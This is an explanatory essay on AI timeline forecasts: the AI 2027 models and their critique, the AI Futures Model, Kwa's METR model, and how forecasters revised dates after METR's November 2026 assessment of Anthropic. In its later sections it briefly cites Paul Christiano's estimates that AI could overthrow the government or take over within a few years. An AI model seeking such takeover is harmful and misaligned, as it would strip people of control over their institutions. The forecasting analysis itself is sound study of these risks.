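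### The two methods behind AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the models that accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario. These models forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone than AC. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 of these AIs for each of its research engineers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

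Their simpler method extends METR's trend. It starts in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of working time. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tasks were real company work timed with the best engineers, but he required ten years for METR's tasks timed with METR's testers.

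They gave a 40–45% chance to an accelerating trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, 45–50% to steady doublings and 10% to a slowing trend. The shape of the trend changes the date by years:

| 80% horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month and a half | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| Ten years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
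| No limit | infinite | never | December 2028 |

The model then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better systems than they have released. In the model, progress also speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. With these adjustments, Lifland's median forecast was August 2027.

Lifland put more weight on the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimates when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a score he and Jurkovic took to be about the level of the best human. The best AI score at the time was roughly 0.6. The method then adds time for each difference between RE-Bench and the real job. Three sets of forecasters, including one from the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimated these gaps. The table gives their medians in months, at the 2024 pace of AI progress.

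| Gap | What AI must also be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long coding projects that come with tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
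| Specialisation | Do the exact projects AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many workers at 30 times the speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | Overcome problems nobody has thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The simulation shortens these waits because it assumes that AI increasingly speeds up research as the gaps close. This method gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

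In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch largely accepted the RE-Bench date, so the disagreement is about the gaps, and it is largest over feedback loops. FutureSearch pointed out that agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked it 3.4 times. Agents that rely so heavily on a score could perform much worse without one.

Later evidence fits FutureSearch's longer estimate better. Greenblatt's 2026 estimates put the difference between easily checked software and ordinary company work at almost two years of progress. Feedback accounts for only part of that difference, but a gap of three months still seems too short.

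A reviewer quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected to the whole approach, because people keep discovering new gaps after AI has crossed the ones they knew about. The reply was that with earlier benchmarks, it had been clearer that solving them was nowhere near enough for superhuman coding. The "everything else" row is meant to cover undiscovered gaps. Lifland's allowance for them is about an eighth of his total, which seems small if the reviewer is right about the history.

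### titotal's criticism and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as "titotal" published a long criticism of both methods, aimed mainly at the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't affect this total, so a model that could only do 15-nanosecond tasks in March 2025 would still reach an infinite horizon by December 2028.

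The model had also treated the 10% as exact, although small changes to it move the date a lot. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of only a few months.

titotal also found that the RE-Bench trend never entered the simulation. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve that put a score of 1.5 in 2026, but the simulation used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The fitted curve depended on a guess too, since they had assumed that scores would level off at around 2. If scores levelled off at 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5.

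The project answered at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). It conceded a bug in how the code calculated AI's effect on the pace of research. In Lifland's version, AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the superhuman coder. Halfway between them, the code took the geometric mean of the two factors:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the extra speed, which is the factor minus 1:

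1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The code therefore greatly overstated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that the AI of a few years earlier had made research slower than it would have been without AI. Fixing this bug alone pushed Lifland's median back by nine months. All the corrections together, including those prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

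The project mostly defended the accelerating curve. It argued that the doubling time should depend on the current horizon, so a model that starts from nanoseconds should start with a much longer doubling time. Under the 10% rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years. This answers the nanosecond example but doesn't justify choosing 10%. Lifland said he intuitively expected acceleration to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, which would make the curve too aggressive at shorter horizons. The project still concluded that it should have given acceleration more than 45%.

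titotal also thought people shouldn't base life decisions on such a weakly supported model. Lifland replied that they can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on how long legal careers will last, even if she never writes down a probability. He is right that refusing to model the question doesn't remove the uncertainty. But that is an argument for making a forecast, and it doesn't make 2027 any more likely.

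### The AI Futures Model

The project released a new model, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. The model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in software. If a company trains with twice as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the future into three stages:

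1. AI automates coding until it reaches AC.
2. AI gets better at research taste until it reaches SAR and no longer needs human researchers.
3. AI improves itself, passing TED-AI on the way to superintelligence. This can speed up or fizzle out, depending on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

In the third stage, research taste alone isn't enough for a runaway process under Lifland's median settings, because each doubling of AI's effect on research would take 20% longer than the one before. But the doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations.

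With median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old model on the accelerating curve. About two years of the difference came from assuming that AI would help less with research before the superhuman coder arrives, partly because the old model had ignored that improvements get harder to find. Revised settings, slower growth in chips and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about a year. The project says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

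To forecast AC, the model still needed an estimate of the time horizon that AC requires. Kokotajlo asked whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those horizons are ten doublings apart, which is almost three and a half years at four months per doubling. His median estimate of the required horizon was three years until April 2026, when he cut it to one year. At that doubling rate, the cut moves AC about six months earlier.

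Kokotajlo's reason was how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Futures Project also added that model to its trend and cited the latest models as a reason for assuming faster doublings, so Opus 4.6 affected the forecast in several ways. This is reasonable if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its measured horizon implied, because AC would then require a shorter horizon. But if Kokotajlo was mainly impressed by the abilities that METR's tasks had already measured, he counted some of the evidence twice.

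The assumed shape of the trend can matter even more than the threshold. In December 2025, replacing Kokotajlo's accelerating trend with steady doublings delayed his forecast date for AC by five years, to 2034. Also using the recent doubling time of about four months brought the date forward to 2030.

### Uplift as the main anchor

In August 2026 the project added two other ways to estimate how capable AI has to be to qualify as an Automated Coder (AC), one based on coding uplift and the other on the leading AI company's revenue. The project calls these two measures and time horizons "anchors". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* prefers uplift to time horizons because people disagree much less about how much uplift an AC would provide. Growth in uplift should also be closer to exponential, so the forecast depends less on a guess about acceleration.

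The project illustrates the idea with a formula simple enough to work by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the formula tracks uplift minus 1, the same quantity that Lifland had meant to use in the old model. If this doubles at a steady rate, then

months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months for the extra output, which is the uplift minus 1. The extra output has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. AC would then arrive in May 2028. The table below shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

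| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now is 1.5 | 5.2 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | 4.2 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Uplift at AC is 10 | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
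| Uplift at AC is 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift at AC is 100 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

Raising the uplift at AC from 10 to 100 adds only 17 months to the forecast, while the plausible range for the time horizon at AC spans years. The full model's median uplift is 32. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because the full model does not account for the fact that companies can also use AIs on coding tasks where they are less efficient than people.

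The present uplift matters most when it is close to 1. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because METR's second trial with developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 and METR thinks those figures are too low. He also considered the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for all AI research labour. He chose a median of 2 by judging how much to trust each of these.

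The doubling time has the weakest support. In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported that their coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The extra output grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. Some of the jump came from Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and adjusting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

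Kokotajlo accepts that staff probably exaggerate the uplift, but points out that this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration had grown, which it may well have. If the true uplift went from 1.2 to 1.7 while the reported figure went from 1.25 to 4, the doubling time would be about seven months, with the same allowance for Mythos Preview. AC would then arrive in early 2029, even if uplift had since reached 2.

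If a forecaster uses the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026 as the present coding uplift, the formula gives AC in four months. It can therefore give almost any date within a few years, depending on how much the forecaster corrects self-reported gains.

In the full model, the forecaster sets the present uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates how capable AI must be before a company would do better with only AIs than with only people. Each doubling takes less time near AC, because AI eventually does every coding task. The model also accounts for changes in how fast computing power and staff grow.

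### Revenue, and how the anchors combine

One advantage of using revenue is that companies report it in dollars. In December 2025, the project extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, and found that it would equal most of the world economy at the end of 2031. The August version instead links revenue to the ECI. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, and the forecaster guesses the leading company's revenue at AC.

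That guess is hard to make, and revenue can rise for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a company using more of its chips to serve customers or making a larger profit on each request. The forecasters also expected Anthropic's tenfold annual growth to slow soon, so they used medians of five- to sevenfold. If AC arrived at ten times the present revenue, it would be 12 months away at tenfold annual growth and 17 months at fivefold.

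The project runs the model separately with each anchor and mixes the results, using weights that each forecaster chooses. Suppose the probability of AC by the end of 2028 is 60% with uplift, 40% with time horizons and 50% with revenue. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the mixture gives

0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% = 52%

Agreement among the parts of a mixture like this doesn't make the result more certain. If all three anchors gave 50%, the result would be 50%. A forecaster who thinks the agreement justifies more certainty has to narrow the distribution herself.

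### Kwa's model with eight parameters

In February 2026, METR published Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. His model has 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Model had 33. Kwa objected that changing one parameter in the larger model, which controls how quickly time horizons accelerate, could move AC from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizons were too poorly defined to estimate that parameter well, so his model doesn't use them.

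Kwa tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. He assumes that AI does those tasks so fast that they never hold anything up, and that people spend all their time on the rest. This multiplies research labour by 1 / (1 − f). At 50% automation the factor is 2, at 90% it is 10 and at 99% it is 100. Two equations describe how software and automation drive each other:

growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

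f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human labour and C is computing power. α and ζ measure how much research gains from extra labour and extra computing power, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. C × S is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. v measures how strongly automation responds to extra effective compute, and σ is the S-shaped function METR uses for time horizons.

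A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and the midpoint is 37.5%. Going from there to 99% multiplies the odds that AI can do a given task by 165. With 1/v at 2.85, the middle of his range, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million. It was growing about 13-fold a year, from a fivefold gain in software efficiency and a 2.6-fold gain in computing power. At that rate, AI would reach 99% in 5.7 years, in autumn 2031.

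Kwa's simulation also lets automation speed up research while growth in computing power slows, and its median for 99% automation is 2032. Raising 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2, the bottom and top of Kwa's range, moves the rough date from the start of 2029 to mid-2034. In METR's sensitivity analysis, 1/v and β affect the date most.

The model is deliberately conservative. It assumes that AI never automates all of the work and that AI capabilities can't accelerate unless labour or computing power does. It also doesn't model research taste separately. Research output in the model still rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. But he spent only about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on its exact dates. He also couldn't test it on earlier years, because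 AI automated so little research before 2025.

Kwa's 2032 and Kokotajlo's 2028 forecasts are closer than they look. In Kwa's formula, an uplift of 20 corresponds to 95% automation, which his model would reach well before 99%. His milestone also covers all AI research, while AC covers only coding.

### When agreement is worth less than it seems

In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that his three anchors had "independently" given nearly the same date for AC. He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they would give, and took the match as some reason for more confidence. The project as a whole called it a somewhat encouraging sign.

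How encouraging it is depends on whether the methods could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each has a typical error of two years. If the errors are independent, the average of three methods has a typical error of 1.15 years. If they have a correlation of 0.8, it is 1.86 years, hardly better than one method alone. For three methods with the same typical error s and correlation ρ,

error of the average = s × √[(1 + 2ρ) / 3]

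Kokotajlo's three anchors probably have highly correlated errors, because they all use the same assumptions about growth in computing power and staff. Each also relies heavily on Anthropic, whose models had the longest horizons on METR's chart, whose staff supplied the uplift surveys, and whose sales shaped the revenue forecast. An unusually good year at Anthropic would make all three dates too early.

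One person, Kokotajlo, also guessed the value of each measure at AC. He already expected AC within a few years, and someone with that expectation may pick lower thresholds for horizon, uplift and revenue even without calculating the dates they imply. The project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the results of the simple uplift formula before choosing his uplift settings.

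The match is still some evidence, because the anchors could have disagreed. If revenue had implied a date of 2040, Kokotajlo would have had to explain why. But the match mainly shows that his views about the three measures are consistent with one another. It would be stronger evidence if a different person had set each threshold without knowing his forecast.

Kwa's result is also only a partial check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes his model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and he took some of his inputs from other timelines models. He showed that the forecast can hold without time horizons or acceleration. But the two models share assumptions about how growing effective compute leads to automated research, and if those assumptions are wrong, both models fail.

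### Allowing for errors nobody has found

None of the project's forecasters simply adopts the model's output. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and a possible shortage of training data. He had also adjusted the *AI 2027* model's output, from December 2028 to 2030, and critics then found errors that justified the later date. He made a smaller adjustment for the new model because he and others had tested it more.

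Kokotajlo also added a year to the model's date in December, although his intuition was that AC would come sooner than the model implied. He widened the range too, leaving a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. In August 2026 he moved the model's date one month earlier, because events had been moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and narrowed the range slightly because his anchors agreed.

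Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's results were overconfident. It gave him a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he cut to 60% and 80%. One of his worries was that AIs might become technically skilled faster than they become trustworthy, and that uplift would then stop following its trend.

These were the resulting forecasts for AC in August, before the project revised them in November:

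| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are about two years apart, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. Kokotajlo gave only a 10% chance that AC would take longer than three years and eight months. That chance is very low, given that the model was less than a year old and its predecessor had needed a correction of more than two years within months of release.

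## How forecasters changed their dates in 2025 and 2026

Most forecasters who publish numbers moved to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026. By August 2026, several were roughly back to their early 2025 dates. In November, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and within days some of these forecasters moved their dates forward by years.

The table gives median dates, except where it gives the probability of reaching a milestone by a fixed date.

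| When | Forecaster | Milestone | Before | After | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2031 | 2033 | Errors in the *AI 2027* model; METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% | No very large jump in 2025 |
| November 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2033 | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |
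| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | 2027 | 2029 | A new model in which AI speeds up research less before AC |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | late 2029 | mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | early 2032 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| April 2026 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | 15% | 26% | Stronger models than expected; very large software projects |
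| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | mid-2028 | November 2027 | Coding uplift and revenue |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | mid-2030 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | end of 2028 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Lifland | SAR | about 2030 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

### There and back

Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing *AI 2027*, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still considered that the most likely year. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that their medians had been somewhat later than 2027. The most likely year can come well before the median. If a forecaster gives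 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 5% to 2030, her most likely year is 2027, but the probabilities don't add up to 50% until the end of 2030.

Forecasters' later changes in 2025 were due in large part to faults they found in their own models. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a shift of roughly three to five years in the median date for full coding automation, mostly because of better modelling. Kokotajlo told a reader of the project's blog that his own shift was smaller, from 2027 to 2029.

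New results played a larger part in the changes of early 2026. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The 80% horizon would have to double 9.3 times to grow from 3 hours 6 minutes to one working year of 2,000 hours, which would take 51 months at the old rate and 37 at Kokotajlo's new one. The AI Futures Project also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

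In April 2025, FutureSearch's forecasters gave a median of 2032 for a superhuman coder. FutureSearch says the *AI 2027* authors drifted towards this more conservative position during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland then "snapped back" in early 2026. By August, Kokotajlo again expected full coding automation in 2027. Lifland had forecast a superhuman coder in 2030 when the scenario came out, and he now forecast an automated coder (AC), which is an easier milestone, in January 2030.

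A forecaster who returns to an old date after more than a year has in effect concluded that AI progressed about as fast as she first expected. The milestone is still closer than when she first gave the date. Kokotajlo's was between two and three years away in April 2025 and 15 months away in August 2026.

Opinion among people who don't publish probabilities seems to have swung in the same way. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" that would take another decade to get right, and that two months later he called them a powerful alien tool. Many people had argued in 2025 that agents would stay unreliable until AI could keep learning on the job. As far as Wiblin could tell, agents became useful without any progress on that problem, so anyone who had moved to later dates because of it had a good reason to move back.

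### The update of 10 November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues used it to estimate that AI alone had accelerated progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. METR's two main figures give about the same answer, since taking 80% of the extra speed in its benchmark estimate of 1.9 gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. An acceleration of this size is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

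The 1.7 figure refers to the pace of progress. Under Greenblatt's rule, a labour uplift of about 2.6 would produce that pace if computing power stayed the same. A labour uplift of 1.7 would make progress 1.34 times as fast.

The AI Futures Project had published its previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three sets, its model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026.

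After the report, all the project's forecasters expected SAR in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which can do virtually any cognitive task as well as top experts, would arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain mistakes, but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

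They used several simple extrapolations as well as their full model:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | sometime in 2027 |
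| Full model, keeping only futures with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research taste extrapolation assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace and that automation adds no further speed. It gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its settings. The faster pace since late 2025 is enough to produce these dates without a runaway process. The extrapolation also assumes that research taste keeps up with overall progress, but Greenblatt argued in April that taste was improving much more slowly than other skills.

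Extending staff's reported uplift gives the latest date and probably relies on the weakest data. Reported uplift rose from 4 in March 2026 to 12 in October. If it kept tripling every seven months, staff would report an uplift of about 280 by June 2028. Such an answer would be hard to interpret, since people already misjudge much smaller gains by a wide margin. Lifland and colleagues say the self-reports may be too high, but they also think an exponential may be too conservative. These two errors would shift the date in opposite directions.

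The automation levels come from Anthropic's own ratings of its research. Claude led under 1% of that research in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in February 2028, while an S-shaped curve passes 90% by February 2027. The late-2027 date falls between these, and two points are too few to tell which shape is right. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, also extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But Claude "leads" work under human supervision, which the company would no longer need at SAR.

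The calculation based on the ECI rests on the inference that, if AI has recently begun to speed up research a lot, each point on the index must now add more uplift than it used to. Lifland and colleagues extend the rate at which this effect has been growing. They get December 2027 if the staff's figures are accurate, and July 2027 if AI made no meaningful contribution a year ago. The second date is earlier because the same rise would have happened in less time.

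In 2023, the researcher Davidson added AI's help with research to Cotra's biological anchors model, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. His newer toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if there is a software-only singularity, in which better software keeps accelerating AI without more chips. It therefore can't be used to estimate how likely that process is.

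Most of these methods use recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement, like that of Kokotajlo's three anchors, adds only a little confidence.

### Keeping only the futures that fit

For the earliest date, Lifland and colleagues used the AI Futures Model with its existing settings, and filtered the results. The procedure works like this:

1. Draw a value for each uncertain setting, such as how quickly research taste improves, and simulate the future. Repeat this many times.
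2. Throw away every simulation in which AI's effect on the pace of progress in November 2026 doesn't match the estimate from METR's report.
3. Find the median date for SAR among the simulations that remain.

Keeping only the simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 gives a date of February 2027, three months after the post. This is earlier than the date from extrapolating research taste because the full model lets automation speed up progress further, and because the simulations that were kept usually start with better research taste. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026.

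In the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, agents could do the engineering but chose their experiments badly. OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the central ideas behind the company's models. A forecaster who takes these findings as evidence that AI's research taste was below a median researcher's in September 2026 should discard many of the simulations that produced the February date.

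Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. This gives later dates because most futures that reach 1.7 in November start below 1.2 in May, and so grow faster. For example, if the extra speed (the factor minus 1) grows exponentially, going from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November means doubling every 3.3 months, while going from 0.1 to 0.7 means doubling every 2.1 months. The extra speed would reach 7, ten times its November level, in October 2027 in the slower case and June 2027 in the faster one.

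Filtering is a form of Bayes' rule, and it is the right way to use a new measurement if the model is sound. But a model that gave the observed result less than a 4% chance may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that the model was broadly right. She thinks METR's result had a 4% chance if the model is broadly right and a 30% chance if it leaves out something important. The two explanations then have weights of 0.9 × 4% = 3.6% and 0.1 × 30% = 3%, so her confidence in the model falls from 90% to about 55%. The February 2027 median applies only if the model is broadly right.

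The few survivors can also be strange, because they reach 1.7 through several settings having extreme values at once, and those values then control everything that follows. If the real cause was something outside the model, such as a burst of hiring, the survivors would fit November 2026 but forecast 2027 poorly.

The measurement could also be wrong. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be 1.24. Suppose the model gave a 72% chance to a true contribution of about 1.2 and a 3% chance to one of about 1.7, and that METR's finding is six times as likely in the second case. The odds of 1.7 against 1.2 are then 18 to 72, so the lower figure is still four times as likely. The filter omits this calculation because it treats 1.7 as known. Someone who trusts the model enough to use the futures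 that pass the filter should arguably also have trusted it enough to doubt the measurement.

As well as using the filter, Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had been wrong. They considered both different settings and changes to the model's structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. Which explanation is right affects the date. If the model only had the wrong settings for how quickly AI becomes useful in research, the filter partly corrects them, but if its structure is wrong, the remaining simulations have the same fault as the discarded ones.

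### Others who moved earlier

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. After METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Greenblatt called this a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, gave about a one-in-three chance that AI companies would build superintelligence within the next year.

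Cotra's published dates had been getting earlier for years. Her 2020 report had a median around 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted her saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". By "naively" she meant that this was the result of an extrapolation, not her own median.

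Paul Christiano's change attracted particular attention. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made chatbots practical, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. In the 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Dwarkesh Patel summarised Christiano's timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026, Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes that figure from Patel's account of their second conversation. It is about twice the probability Christiano gave in 2023 for the whole period to 2030, though the milestones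 may not be identical.

Christiano set out his reasons that month in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto. He thought AI had produced more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and he asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but is also getting much more attention and investment. In the published version of the lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he expects much faster gains within the next year or two as AI starts to automate AI research.

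The comparison holds only if researchers can test most useful ideas in machine learning with about as few resources as a program needs to check a formal proof. If they can't, AI could transform mathematics years before it automates its own development.

Christiano also saw no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years, and thought another ten years of progress reasonably likely. He called the risk of an AI takeover high within three years and material within six to eighteen months. These warnings shouldn't be read as medians for SAR, because takeover also depends on what AI systems try to do and how well people control them.

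Mowshowitz holds a less extreme view, for different reasons. He puts SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He argues that because progress is roughly exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates can change the date dramatically, so people should prepare both for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and for it not arriving.

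He made only minor changes to his forecast after METR's report. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and about six weeks before the report Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5. He thinks anyone who made a large update in November should have updated earlier. This is a fair criticism of people who had ignored the companies' statements. But companies have reasons to exaggerate, and METR's staff had not expected a large speedup, so their agreement was some new evidence even for a forecaster who had read all those statements.

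### Reasons to move less

Toby Ord thinks the benchmark scores show an acceleration by a factor of only about 1.4. Rodriguez explains that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and Ord allows for this. On his reading the result is hardly surprising, because if AI caused 80% of the increase, its contribution would be a factor of 1.32, just above the top of the range Greenblatt had expected. Shlegeris replied that the scores were only the part of METR's case that Anthropic hadn't redacted, and not the main reason for its conclusion.

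The argument depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who was alarmed by the findings, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic later stated, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one, which supports METR. The company based this on the current pace and its expectations for its next models. Anthropic has seen the redacted evidence, but it also gains from persuading investors that its technology is improving quickly.

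The economist Karthik Tadepalli changed his mind in the opposite direction from most people. He had tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced by it. On 22 November, he wrote in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that he had become less and less comfortable with that position.

One of Tadepalli's objections is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. He calculates that if that computing power grew to twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even with no extra help from AI. Dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.5 to explain. He thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more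 chips.

Some of that growth would still be an indirect effect of AI, since AI made the extra chips worthwhile. But a company has a limited number of chips it can move from other uses to experiments, so an acceleration that depends on moving them is less likely to continue than one that comes from better AI.

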